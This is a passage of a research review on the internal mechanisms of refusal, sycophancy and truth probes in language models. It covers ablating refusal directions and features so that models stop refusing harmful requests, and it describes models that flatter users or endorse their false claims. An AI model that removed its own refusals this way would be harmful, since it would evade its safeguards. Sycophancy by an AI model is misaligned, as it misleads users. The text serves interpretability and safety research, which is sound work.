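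Refusals can also be separated by topic. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes a method that reduced a Chinese model's refusals on political topics while keeping 99% of its safety performance on a benchmark of harmful requests. Refusal is also distinct from moral disapproval. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found one direction by comparing requests a model refused with requests it answered, and another by comparing approving moral judgments with disapproving ones. The two directions had a similarity of about 0.1 in OLMo-3 7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B. Ablating the refusal direction in OLMo reduced refusals from 25% to zero but barely changed the model's moral judgments.

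Each of these comparisons defines refusal differently. Subtracting answered harmless requests from refused harmful ones mixes the presence of harm with the act of refusing. Subtracting answered harmful requests instead keeps harm roughly constant, and in the eleven-category study this gave a direction whose similarity to the usual one was only about 0.5. Comparing refusing and helpful answers to the same question keeps the request constant but measures text that the model has already read or written. Each direction is evidence about the refusals in its own comparison, and researchers need separate tests to show that it also controls refusals given for other reasons.

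## The components downstream of the refusal direction, and their backups

To find out whether refusal depends on only a few components, researchers have to identify the attention heads and MLPs that turn the refusal direction into a refusal, and those that write to that direction. A small share of the network transmits the effect of a refusal vector, but when researchers ablate features that normally contribute to refusal, others seem to take their place.

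### Tracing the steering effect

Methods for finding circuits usually compare two different prompts and look at a single predicted token. Steering needs a different comparison, because the prompt stays the same and the effect builds up over a whole answer. Cheng and colleagues therefore compared steered and unsteered runs on the same text, in five steps:

1. They generated one answer with the vector and one without, and kept the prompts on which steering turned a refusal into an answer or the reverse.
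2. They fed one of the two answers back into the model, with and without the vector. At each token position they noted which next token each run rated highest, and skipped positions where the two runs agreed.
3. At the remaining positions they computed m, the score of the steered run's preferred token minus the score of the unsteered run's.
4. For each connection between components, they estimated how much m would change if only that connection carried its steered value, and averaged the estimates over all positions and answers.
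5. They built a circuit from the highest-scoring connections, set all the others to their unsteered values, and measured how much of the change in m survived.

Testing each connection separately would take too many runs, so the fourth step uses an approximation. For a connection from component u to component v,

effect on m ≈ (u with steering − u without)ᵀ × (average gradient of m at v)

The gradient gives the sensitivity of m to what v receives. Cheng and colleagues averaged it over ten steering strengths, from a tenth of the vector to all of it, since the sensitivity can change as steering gets stronger. The fifth step gives the circuit's faithfulness:

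faithfulness = (m with the circuit only − m without steering) / (m with full steering − m without steering)

If m is −4 without steering, 6 with full steering and 4.5 with the circuit alone, the faithfulness is 8.5/10, or 85%. Cheng and colleagues used this measure to find, as mentioned earlier, that 8% to 11% of the connections in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B recover 85% of the effect. The 8% to 11% counts only connections from the steering layer onward, because the vector can't change anything earlier. The connections outside the circuit recovered almost none of the effect by themselves, so there was no sign of a second route that could produce it.

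The circuit also depends little on how the researchers obtained the vector. In Gemma and Llama, they trained two more vectors, one to make the desired answers more likely and one to favor them over undesired answers. The cosine similarities between the three vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, yet their circuits overlapped by roughly 90%, and each vector kept most of its effect when restricted to a circuit found for another. Random circuits twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect. Vectors with low cosine similarity can evidently work through the same components. The three vectors were not fully independent, though, because the researchers applied them all at the same layer and produced some of the training answers for the two learned vectors by steering with the difference-in-means vector.

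Setting the steering vector's least influential coordinates to zero preserved most of its effect until about 85% of the coordinates were gone in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama. Deleting up to about 40% of the coordinates at random also did little harm, which Cheng and colleagues interpret as a sign that many coordinates carry the refusal signal redundantly. It could also mean that the original vector was stronger than necessary. Deleting 40% at random leaves, on average, 60% of the vector's dot product with whatever a later component reads, so it resembles steering at 60% strength. A sparser vector also doesn't imply that fewer heads or MLPs respond to it.

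### Why this may not be the circuit for ordinary refusals

An attention head computes scores that determine how much it reads from each position, and it determines what to copy from there. Cheng and colleagues froze each of these at its unsteered value in turn. Freezing all the scores reduced the success of steering by an average of 8.8 percentage points over the three models, compared with 64 points for freezing what the heads copy. Removing the vector's direct effect on the MLPs reduced it by 45 points.

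A short calculation suggests why the scores matter so little. The vector s enters at every token position, and a head's weights a₁, a₂, … over those positions always add up to 1. Let W be the matrix that turns what the head reads into its output. Ignoring normalization, the output is

Σ aⱼW(xⱼ + αs) = Σ aⱼWxⱼ + αWs

The last term is the same whichever positions the head reads from. But in an ordinary refusal, the evidence of harm starts in particular words of the request, and attention has to move it to the position where the reply begins. The scores could therefore be essential to ordinary refusals even though they matter little for steering.

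The steering circuit also leaves out the layers before the vector is added, where the model may recognize harm. And an injected vector can work through a pathway that is normally dormant, like the one in the three-neuron network of Makelov and colleagues. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that a trained patch can activate such a pathway even when its change is no larger than the natural difference between two runs. A more direct test would be to disable the circuit in an unsteered model and see whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

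### The hydra effect

Researchers had already found that parts of a language model can compensate for one another. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements, such as which sport a player plays. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output from other prompts. In some cases, a later attention layer then contributed more to the model's answer. Late MLPs, which often lower the score of the top answer, lowered it less. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, where these two changes together made up for about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues left open whether features behave the same way.

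A dormant backup is hard to find because it can look like an irrelevant component in a normal run. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) therefore measured the effect of ablating each attention head before and after removing a chosen set of main heads, and ranked the heads by the increase. They tested this on GPT-2 Small, using the task in which the model has to supply the name "Mary". Removing the three main heads lowered the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight known backup heads roughly tripled their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backups at their normal output, the preference fell by a further 0.57.

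The ranking separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.40 when the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss disturbed the model about as much. The backups were therefore responding to the loss of the original three heads, not to damage in general. In a wider set of twelve tests, however, the ranking correlated only weakly with the measured repair, at 0.12 on average.

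Some apparent repair involves no backup. Transformers rescale the residual stream before they read from it, so removing one part of the stream makes the rest larger. For example, scaling (3, 4) to length one gives (0.6, 0.8), but scaling it after removing the first coordinate gives (0, 1). The second coordinate grows from 0.8 to 1 although no component has responded. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, estimate that this rescaling could account for up to about 30% of self-repair. They ablated single attention heads in several families of models and found that the repair was incomplete and varied greatly across tokens. Rescaling doesn't explain the backups in GPT-2 Small, because they stood out even more clearly when Gong and colleagues held the scaling fixed.

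Rushing and Nanda also suggest why backups might exist even if no part of the model is built to be one. Each layer may correct whatever is still wrong in a draft answer held in the residual stream. If an early head fails to do a task, the signal that the task needs doing remains in the stream, and a later head can respond to it. They present this as speculation and note, as evidence against it, that some kinds of head don't seem to have backups.

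### Refusal features that switch on late

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found an apparent hydra effect among refusal features. They searched the SAE features of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B in three stages, using 861 harmful prompts. The first stage collected features with directions close to the refusal direction and enlarged the set until ablating the set ended the refusal. The second discarded features with little effect on the probability that the answer begins with "I", a common opening for refusals. This left 2,538 different features in Gemma and 110 in Llama.

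The third stage trained a classifier on pairs of features as well as single ones to find features that interact with those already selected. This raised the totals to 2,702 and 556. But the classifier learned to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, so the features it links may reflect harmful content more than refusal.

The evidence for redundancy is that many features selected in the second stage, 1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama, were inactive on prompts for which the search had selected them. Ablating a feature sets its activation to zero, so ablating an inactive one should change nothing. But leaving these features out reduced the number of prompts on which ablation ended refusal from about 284 (33%) to 103 in Gemma, and from about 603 (70%) to 372 in Llama.

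The simplest explanation is that the dormant features switch on when the active ones are ablated, and keep the refusal going unless they are ablated too. When Prakash and colleagues ablated only the active features, many of the dormant ones did switch on. The researchers also forced dormant features on at the start of harmless prompts. Gemma then called meditation potentially harmful and, at a higher setting, refused to discuss it. Llama wrote garbled text that repeated "no", which is much weaker evidence of a link to refusal.

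### Testing the alternatives

An SAE doesn't reproduce a model's activations exactly, and using its imperfect copy could damage the model. Prakash and colleagues avoided this by adding the reconstruction error back, so the residual stream changes only by what the ablated features contribute:

x' = x − Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here fᵢ is the activation of an ablated feature and dᵢ is its direction. If every fᵢ is zero, x' equals x. Reconstruction error therefore can't explain why including the inactive features in the ablation made a difference.

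An SAE is trained on normal activations and may represent altered ones poorly, so a feature that activates after an ablation may not have its usual meaning. Prakash and colleagues cite an estimate that two SAEs trained on the same data share only about 30% of their features. A different SAE might therefore represent the same signal with fewer features, in which case some of the apparent redundancy would come from the SAE rather than the model.

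The selection procedure was also noisy. It tested features in random groups and kept or discarded each group whole, so an inactive feature could be kept because it shared a group with an important one. Prakash and colleagues reduced this risk by running the selection three times and using only the features kept in every run. Noise might explain why some inactive features were selected, but not why leaving them out made the ablation less effective.

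Rushing and Nanda raise a more serious concern, that ablation can produce abnormal activations that no input would produce and that models have not learned to respond to coherently. In Llama, ablating the selected features raised the average prediction loss on general text from 2.46 to 3.35, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 2.4. Ablating the refusal direction left the loss at 2.46. In Gemma, ablating the selected features raised the loss only from 3.40 to 3.55.

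As a control, Prakash and colleagues ablated equal numbers of random active features. This ended no refusals in Llama and five in Gemma. The selected features are therefore unusual, but ablating the random ones may have disturbed the model less. Gong and colleagues' control was stronger because it matched the amount of disturbance.

The location of Llama's dormant features is also evidence against the idea that they are backup detectors of harm. About 74% of them switched on at system tokens, and about 97% of those did so at the marker that opens the text. As McGrath and colleagues note, activations at one position in such a model never depend on later positions. The marker comes before the request, so a feature that switches on there must be responding to the ablation itself, not to anything in the request. It could still affect refusal, because later positions can use information from the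 marker. In Gemma, the opening marker accounted for only 16% of the activity, so backups that respond to the request are more plausible there.

These features may also not all have been dormant. In a follow-up analysis, Prakash and colleagues ablated the inactive features alone and kept only the prompts on which this made a difference. If the features had been inactive throughout, ablating them could not have made a difference on any prompt. Some may have been active at positions the first check missed, such as while the model was writing its answer. Overall, the case for dormant refusal features is reasonably good in Gemma and weaker in Llama.

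### Backups, counterweights and suppressed features

A component can also seem to take over without switching on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent backups are really counterweights, which oppose a signal all along and oppose it less when it weakens. They asked four models to judge statements as true or false, and varied the signal in one or two important neurons. The signal's strength λ ran from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). Over this range, the contribution E of another component to the right answer was close to a straight line:

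E = own + γλ

The first term doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is negative for a counterweight. Suppose own = 1 and γ = −1. In a normal run, the contribution is 1 − 1 = 0, so the component seems irrelevant. Without the signal, the contribution is 1, which looks like a backup switching on, even though the component follows the same rule in both cases.

Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Of the ten GPT-2 Small heads tested, seven followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the backups reported in GPT-2 Small were already part of the normal computation. Their evidence on larger models comes from one true-or-false token, and they chose components whose outputs favor or suppress words about truth and falsehood, so counterweights may be less common in refusal.

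Refusal features could combine both patterns, because an SAE feature is active only when its input passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is zero, the prompt contributes 3 to a feature's input, and other features contribute −4, so the total is −1 and the feature is inactive. Ablating those other features raises the total to 3, and the feature becomes active. The feature then looks like a dormant backup, even though its input changed gradually.

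Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, call a feature suppressed if the prompt pushes it toward activity while other features hold it down. They studied five Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, using features from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but describe what an MLP computes from its input. Their main experiment examined features that were active during refusals, comparing refused requests with reworded versions that the model answered. With the reworded requests, suppression of the features their measure ranked highest typically rose two- to fourfold, and those features' activation fell by up to 80%. Strengthening the suppressing features without changing the prompt also stopped up to 29% of refusals, compared with 5% for random features. This supports suppression as a mechanism, but it doesn't show that suppression kept the dormant features in Prakash and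 colleagues' experiment inactive.

Restoring a suppressed feature rarely brought the refusal back, so Swain and Dutta suggest that refusal is distributed over several features. That doesn't mean the features can replace one another. In one model, silencing the most important feature ended 82.5% of the refusals tested, and an effective backup would have preserved most of them. Both results make sense if several features must together reach a threshold. Losing one feature could then end a refusal, and if several were missing, restoring just one might not bring it back.

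In Qwen3-8B, the highest-ranked features wrote away from the refusal direction, even though silencing them ended some refusals. A search that starts from features aligned with the refusal direction, like the one Prakash and colleagues used, would tend to miss them.

### How a bottleneck can have backups

A single direction can be a bottleneck even if the features that produce refusal are redundant. In the earlier toy network, two harm detectors wrote to the same bottleneck, and dormant backups can do the same if they write to the same direction as the main features. Suppose that on a harmful request, feature A writes 1 along the refusal direction r̂. Feature B, in a later layer, writes 1 minus the amount already along r̂, but never less than zero. The model refuses if the final amount is at least 0.5.

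| Intervention | Amount that B finds | B writes | Final amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 1 | refuses |
| ablate A | 0 | 1 | 1 | refuses |
| ablate B | 1 | 0 | 1 | refuses |
| ablate A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | complies |
| ablate r̂ before B only | 0 | 1 | 1 | refuses |
| ablate r̂ at every layer | 0 | 1, then erased | 0 | complies |

Ablating either feature alone has no effect, and deleting the weights behind A wouldn't remove refusal either. Directional ablation removes refusal even if nobody has found B, because it erases whatever any feature writes along r̂, as long as it also acts after B. This could explain why a single direction controls refusal so well even though Prakash and colleagues needed large sets of features to end it. They also found that, on harmful prompts, the residual stream aligned more and more with the refusal direction up to the layer where they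 had measured it, which is what we would expect if many layers contribute.

Researchers could test this example by ablating the active features. The component along the refusal direction should fall and then recover in a later layer, and holding the dormant features at zero should prevent the recovery. Gong and colleagues ran the equivalent test on backup heads in GPT-2 Small. Features that write away from the refusal direction, like those in Qwen3-8B, don't fit the example and must affect refusal in some other way.

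## Sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise

Researchers studying refusal have mostly asked how many parts of a model produce one behavior. Sycophancy is less clearly a single behavior, because the word covers both endorsing a user's false claim and flattering the user. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers use the term inconsistently, and that systems resistant to one form of sycophancy still show others.

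Researchers could steer "sycophancy" with a single vector by 2023. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* built one from multiple-choice questions in which one answer matched the user's views. In response to a user who proposed eating only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 7B called it a great idea when the vector was added and warned about sugar and fat when it was subtracted. The first reply both agrees with the user and praises the idea, so it doesn't show whether the vector controls agreement or praise.

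The effects were modest. GPT-4 rated the 7B model's open-ended answers for sycophancy on a scale up to 10. Adding the vector raised the average rating from 0.58 to 1.26, and subtracting it lowered the average to 0.26. On multiple-choice questions, the 13B model gave the sycophantic answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering. Subtracting the vector lowered this to 0.56, but adding it also lowered it, to 0.60.

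*Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) still builds such a vector, averaging over 100 pairs of answers in which one endorses a user's false belief and the other corrects it. The two answers differ in both truth and agreement with the user, so the vector could reflect either difference.

### Two kinds of agreement, and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tried to separate these possibilities. Suppose a user says, "I believe 18 − 12 = 5." A model that also answers 5 shows sycophantic agreement. If the user says 6 and the model answers 6, that is genuine agreement. If the model opens with "You are brilliant", it shows sycophantic praise, whichever number follows. In symbols, if c is the user's claim, y the model's answer and y* the truth, then

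sycophantic agreement: y = c and c ≠ y*

genuine agreement: y = c and c = y*

A model that repeats a false claim may not know the right answer, so Vennemeyer and colleagues kept only questions that the model could answer correctly when the user expressed no opinion. The right answer had to be at least about 2.7 times as probable as the next most likely one, and at least 80% of 50 sampled answers had to be correct. An earlier version of the paper also required low overall uncertainty and stable results across paraphrases.

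They applied this to arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple statements, such as which country a city is in. They used templates to generate responses for every combination of true or false claims, agreement or disagreement, and praise or no praise. For each behavior, they computed a difference-in-means direction from activations at the end of the response.

In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were nearly identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.6 by layer 20 and 0.07 by layer 25, then partly recovered from layer 35 onward. The praise direction's similarity to both stayed below 0.2 throughout. Four other models, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. In the largest, Llama 3.3 70B, a classifier mislabeled 4,213 of 10,000 sycophantic agreements as genuine when it used early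 layers, compared with 749 when it used late layers.

All three behaviors can therefore be read from the model's activations, and the two kinds of agreement become distinguishable partway through the network. But the activations came from finished responses, so these directions, like those for refusing on instruction, may not capture what leads a model to start such a response.

### Steering one behavior at a time

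Vennemeyer and colleagues next added each direction to the residual stream and measured all three behaviors. They defined selectivity at a layer as

selectivity = |change in the target behavior| / |largest change in another behavior|

with a small minimum for the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Averaged over layers, the ratios were:

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic praise |
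|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 23.1 | 17.2 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.3 | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 | 8.0 | 36.8 |

An average of ratios can exaggerate selectivity. If a vector changes its target behavior by 10 percentage points at each of two layers, and changes another behavior by 0.1 points at the first layer and 10 at the second, the ratios are 100 and 1. Their average is 50.5, even though the vector wasn't selective at the second layer.

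A more serious problem is that the controlled experiment can't rule out a single mechanism behind both sycophantic and genuine agreement. Because of the filter, the unsteered model accepted every true claim and almost no false ones, so the researchers steered sycophantic agreement only upward and genuine agreement only downward. A single vector for agreement in general would produce the same results. Adding it would make the model accept false claims but couldn't raise its acceptance of true claims, which was already at the maximum. Subtracting it would make the model reject true claims but could barely lower its acceptance of false ones, which was already near zero.

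The test on the SycophancyEval benchmark is more informative because both kinds of agreement could rise or fall. It used 2,451 questions about common misconceptions. In one, the user suggests that there is a secret military base under Denver's airport. Before steering, 49.8% of Qwen3-30B's answers agreed with a false claim and 6.2% agreed with a true one.

| Vector | Strength | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement |
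|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 49.8% | 6.2% |
| sycophantic agreement | −32 | 45.3% | 6.0% |
| sycophantic agreement | +32 | 52.7% | 6.3% |
| genuine agreement | −32 | 49.6% | 5.3% |
| genuine agreement | +32 | 50.7% | 9.1% |

Each vector affected its own target more than the other kind of agreement, which is evidence against a single mechanism controlling both. Vennemeyer and colleagues calculate a selectivity of 25.7 for the sycophantic agreement vector, but this figure depends on changes in genuine agreement of 0.1 and 0.2 points, or about two and five answers. Genuine agreement was also rare to begin with, so the difference is smaller relative to the starting rates. Subtracting the vector reduced sycophantic agreement by 9% and genuine agreement by 3%, a ratio of about three to one. All four interventions also moved both kinds of agreement in the same direction, which would be expected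 if the vectors shared a component for agreement in general.

Steering had little effect in absolute terms. Even at eight times the highest strength used in the controlled experiment, the model agreed with false claims in 45.3% of its answers.

### Projecting out the other directions

The researchers also checked whether each direction depended on the others. They collected a behavior's directions from all the datasets, ablated them, and tried to detect each behavior again. Detection of sycophantic agreement fell to chance when they ablated its own directions, but this is largely a mathematical consequence of ablation.

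The other combinations are more useful. Removing the genuine agreement directions made sycophantic agreement harder to detect in roughly the first ten layers, but not later. Removing the praise directions affected neither kind of agreement. A steering vector still changed its target behavior selectively after the researchers removed the parts it shared with the other two behaviors, so the vectors evidently don't work only through their overlap. For the two kinds of agreement, however, this test has the same problem with maximum and minimum rates.

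It also doesn't show that the behaviors stay separate in later layers, where orthogonal directions can still affect each other, as they did for refusal.

### One agreement signal and one truth signal

The change in geometry across layers has another possible explanation. Suppose a model has one signal for agreeing with the user and another, of strength s, for whether the answer is true:

| Response | Agreement signal | Truth signal |
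|---|---|---|
| sycophantic agreement | 1 | −s |
| genuine agreement | 1 | s |
| correct disagreement | −1 | s |
| incorrect disagreement | −1 | −s |

Subtracting the average of the other three responses from each kind of agreement gives directions proportional to (1, −s) and (1, s). Their cosine similarity is

(1 − s²) / (1 + s²)

The similarity is 1 when the truth signal is absent, 0.6 when s = 0.5, and 0 when s = 1. The fall that Vennemeyer and colleagues measured could therefore come from a truth signal that gradually grows while a single agreement signal stays the same.

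Selective steering is also compatible with this explanation. If s = 1, the sycophantic agreement vector pushes the model toward agreement and away from truth. Both effects favor repeating a false claim, but on a true claim they oppose each other and can cancel, leaving genuine agreement unchanged.

The two explanations describe the same plane using different axes, so steering within it can't show which is right. Researchers would have to find which components write to and read from the plane. The difference matters for localization because, if the model combines general agreement with a truth signal, no part of the model is dedicated to sycophantic agreement, and both signals would be worth keeping.

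### Where the user's opinion enters

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the components behind sycophantic agreement. They used multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly when the user gave no opinion but incorrectly when the user named a wrong option. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and measured how much this restored the correct answer.

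In Llama-3.1-8B, some attention heads before layer 17 mattered only when the user had stated an opinion, and their outputs encoded the option the user had named. Heads from layer 17 onward also mattered in a control where the user stated no opinion and the researchers swapped the letters of two options. These later heads seem to retrieve whichever answer the model gives, whether sycophantic or correct.

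Ablating a small set of the early heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement but barely reduced accuracy on questions without an opinion. This is good evidence that few components carry the user's opinion in Llama. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the signal was spread over more heads. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) also found the most predictive signal in a small group of middle-layer heads, and intervening on those heads reduced sycophantic reversals more than other interventions.

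But a head that carries the user's opinion may not be specific to sycophancy. Chen and colleagues tested only false opinions, and the same heads may carry true ones. Ablating them could then prevent the model from using correct information that only the user has provided. Tests on questions that don't include a user's opinion would not reveal this loss.

The mechanism also depends on how the user applies pressure. Eight of the ten most important early heads stayed the same when the user described the answer without naming it, and eight stayed the same when the user proposed it only after the model had replied. Only four stayed the same when the user just asked "Are you sure?" Some of the heads specific to that question encoded the model's original, correct answer, apparently to suppress it.

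Behaviors that a model represents separately can also rely on the same components. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, used system prompts to make Gemma-2-9B agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. A classifier distinguished the three modes perfectly from layer 14 onward, but the modes relied largely on the same attention heads. The approval-seeking mode was the easiest to reproduce. Eight directions recovered 98% of its effect, but no head was specific to it.

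Removing the directions for any of the modes changed the model's predictions less than 7% as much as wiping out the whole layer did. Jain and colleagues interpret this as redundancy. But they removed the directions at a single layer and only at the last token, so the model could have recovered the signal from other positions or rebuilt it later.

### Praise in artificial and natural settings

The evidence for separating praise from agreement is stronger, because their directions were nearly orthogonal at every depth in all five models. But Vennemeyer and colleagues made the two easy to separate by inserting the praise into responses themselves and varying it independently of agreement. They varied the wording and included neutral remarks as controls, so the praise direction probably captures more than a few flattering words. Still, if some earlier signal normally makes a model both agree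 and flatter, such as a tendency to please the user, prewritten responses could hide it.

The steering test was also artificial, because the researchers made the model continue the words "you are" and used a classifier to score the adjective it chose. The test shows that the vector changes how favorably a model describes the user once it has started describing them, but not whether the vector makes the model start flattering people or whether subtracting it would stop flattery that occurs naturally. The misconception questions couldn't test this either, since the responses contained no praise.

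Natural praise also seems to occur mainly in other settings. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) measured whether praise exceeded what the user's contribution and expected ability deserved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excessive praise in 41.9% of responses about moral reasoning, but only 1.3% of those about economics and 0.3% of those about chemistry. A direction derived from praise for simple arithmetic and factual claims may therefore miss the praise that users most often receive.

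The steering study's vector may also control praise in general, rather than only excessive praise, because the study had no examples of deserved praise. The study introduced the user as a mathematics professor, so calling them brilliant for subtracting 12 from 18 was clearly excessive, though the same words might be reasonable encouragement for a five-year-old.

### What removing sycophancy would require

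Suppressing praise could leave a model that accepts false claims just as readily, and suppressing agreement could leave the flattery. This separation counts against a single, removable sycophancy mechanism, but praise and each kind of agreement could still be localized separately. The evidence that they can be read and controlled is reasonably good. It is much less certain whether each is carried by a small part of the model or can be removed without affecting other behaviors.

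Sycophantic agreement may divide further, depending on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared steering vectors for giving in on a matter of fact and for giving up a neutral position to endorse the user's opinion. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma-3-12B but −0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, the lowest rates with a combined vector were 11% for factual sycophancy and 14% for opinion sycophancy. Using two vectors with separate strengths lowered these to 9% and 7%, though part of the improvement may come from having more settings to try.

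Reducing agreement with false claims isn't enough to show that an intervention targets sycophancy. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, presented Llama-3-8B with opposite claims on the same topic, such as "cats are better than dogs" and "dogs are better than cats". On some topics, the model usually agreed with both. Steering from agreement toward disagreement reduced agreement on these topics by 89%, but it also reduced agreement with established facts, such as the Earth being round, by 14% to 20%, depending on the comparison.

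The activations for sycophantic and factual agreement lay in largely different subspaces, but the vector overlapped with both about equally. Buchan suggests that the difference in effect arises later, as the model generates its answer. A simpler possibility is that the model's knowledge also supports agreement with true claims, so reversing that agreement takes stronger steering. Before steering, agreement was above 90% for both kinds of claim, too close to the maximum to show how strongly the model favored each answer. When the prompt no longer asked the model to talk like a friend, a weaker version of the same steering reduced agreement with true claims from 100% to 70%.

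Ablating the sycophantic agreement direction could also make the model worse at rejecting false claims. In the example with an agreement signal and a truth signal, correct disagreement is (−1, 1) when s = 1, the exact opposite of sycophantic agreement at (1, −1). Ablation would set both to zero, removing the signal for rejecting a false claim along with the signal for accepting it. Subtracting the sycophantic agreement vector would instead push the model toward correct disagreement.

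## Truthfulness directions

The example with an agreement signal and a truth signal assumed that a model has a single truth signal. Researchers have looked for one with truth probes, linear probes that separate true statements from false ones. The direction a truth probe uses is called a truth direction. These probes are often almost perfectly accurate, yet moving the activations along the same direction may hardly change what the model writes.

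### The case for one direction

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 models simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words. They recorded the residual stream at the end of each statement, because copying activations from a true statement to a false one at that point changed the model's true-or-false answer. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish words.

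Similar wording doesn't explain this transfer. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probes with a classifier that used only the words of each statement. The classifier scored 0.49 (chance is 0.5), while the probes from both models scored 0.97. But a probe trained on "x is larger than y" and tested on "x is smaller than y" scored 0.07 in the 13B model and 0.55 in the 70B model. The 13B probe was nearly always wrong, as if it measured whether the first number was larger rather than whether the statement was true.

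Li, Patel and colleagues used truth directions for steering in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023). They trained a probe on each attention head of LLaMA-7B, using TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, and the best probe was 83.3% accurate. They then added a vector to the output of the heads with the most accurate probes while the model wrote its answers. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, this raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. A model can also avoid falsehoods by answering "I have no comment", and stronger steering produced more of these answers. However, Wang and Veitch showed that trained edits at randomly chosen heads often work as well.

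A model may learn a truth direction because it helps predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear near other true statements. The transformer first memorized individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly, which improved its predictions. A model might therefore use a truth direction to estimate how reliable the surrounding text is, which is different from using it to choose a truthful answer.

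### Accurate probes that steer poorly

Marks and Tegmark also compared directions found by logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, with directions found by the difference in means. They added each vector to the activations on false statements about Spanish words and measured how far the model moved toward calling them true. A score of 0 means the vector had no effect, and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones.

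| Source of the vector | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference in means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| "larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

The two methods derived vectors from true and false statements. These vectors classified the test statements about equally well, but they had very different steering effects in the 13B model. Adding the "smaller than" statements made the probes more accurate but weakened the steering effect.

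An accurate probe can be a poor steering vector. Suppose truth moves an activation by (1, 0), while the topic moves it by varying amounts along (0.6, 0.8). The best classifier uses the direction orthogonal to the topic's, (0.8, −0.6), which separates true from false perfectly. Raising the probe's score by as much as truth does requires adding (0.64, −0.48) along that direction. But this equals (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8), so it changes the topic as well as the truth. If the topics are balanced, the difference between the mean true and mean false activations is (1, 0), which changes only the truth.

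The vectors in the last row of the table show the opposite mismatch. They came from nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. They classified truth poorly as probes, and worse than chance on some datasets, but the difference-in-means vector steered well. The steering test couldn't distinguish a truth vector from a likelihood vector, because truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95 in the statements about Spanish words. Negated statements would make a better test because their likely ending is usually false.

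Li and colleagues found a similar gap in LLaMA-7B. Its combined score was 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with random directions, 34.8% with the probes' directions, and 42.3% with the difference in means.

Tiwari and colleagues broke a truth probe into SAE features in Gemma-2-9B, with the model instructed to answer deceptively. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 that most affected the model's answer. Ablating features that were in both groups flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features aligned only with the probe and 1% for random ones. The difference was smaller, at 12.2% and 8.5%, when the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. In one test, 86 of 90 flips were from "True" to "False", so even the features that affected the answer may have pushed the model toward the word "True" rather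 than the correct answer.

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), ablating a probe's direction in Minerva-7B had almost no effect. On 25 prompts where the model had suppressed a true answer, this ablation never restored it, while ablating the direction for the false answer's token restored it in 11 cases. The researchers intervened only in layers 19 to 29, but falsehood was most readable in earlier layers, where the probe's direction might have mattered.

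### Probes that fail on new tasks

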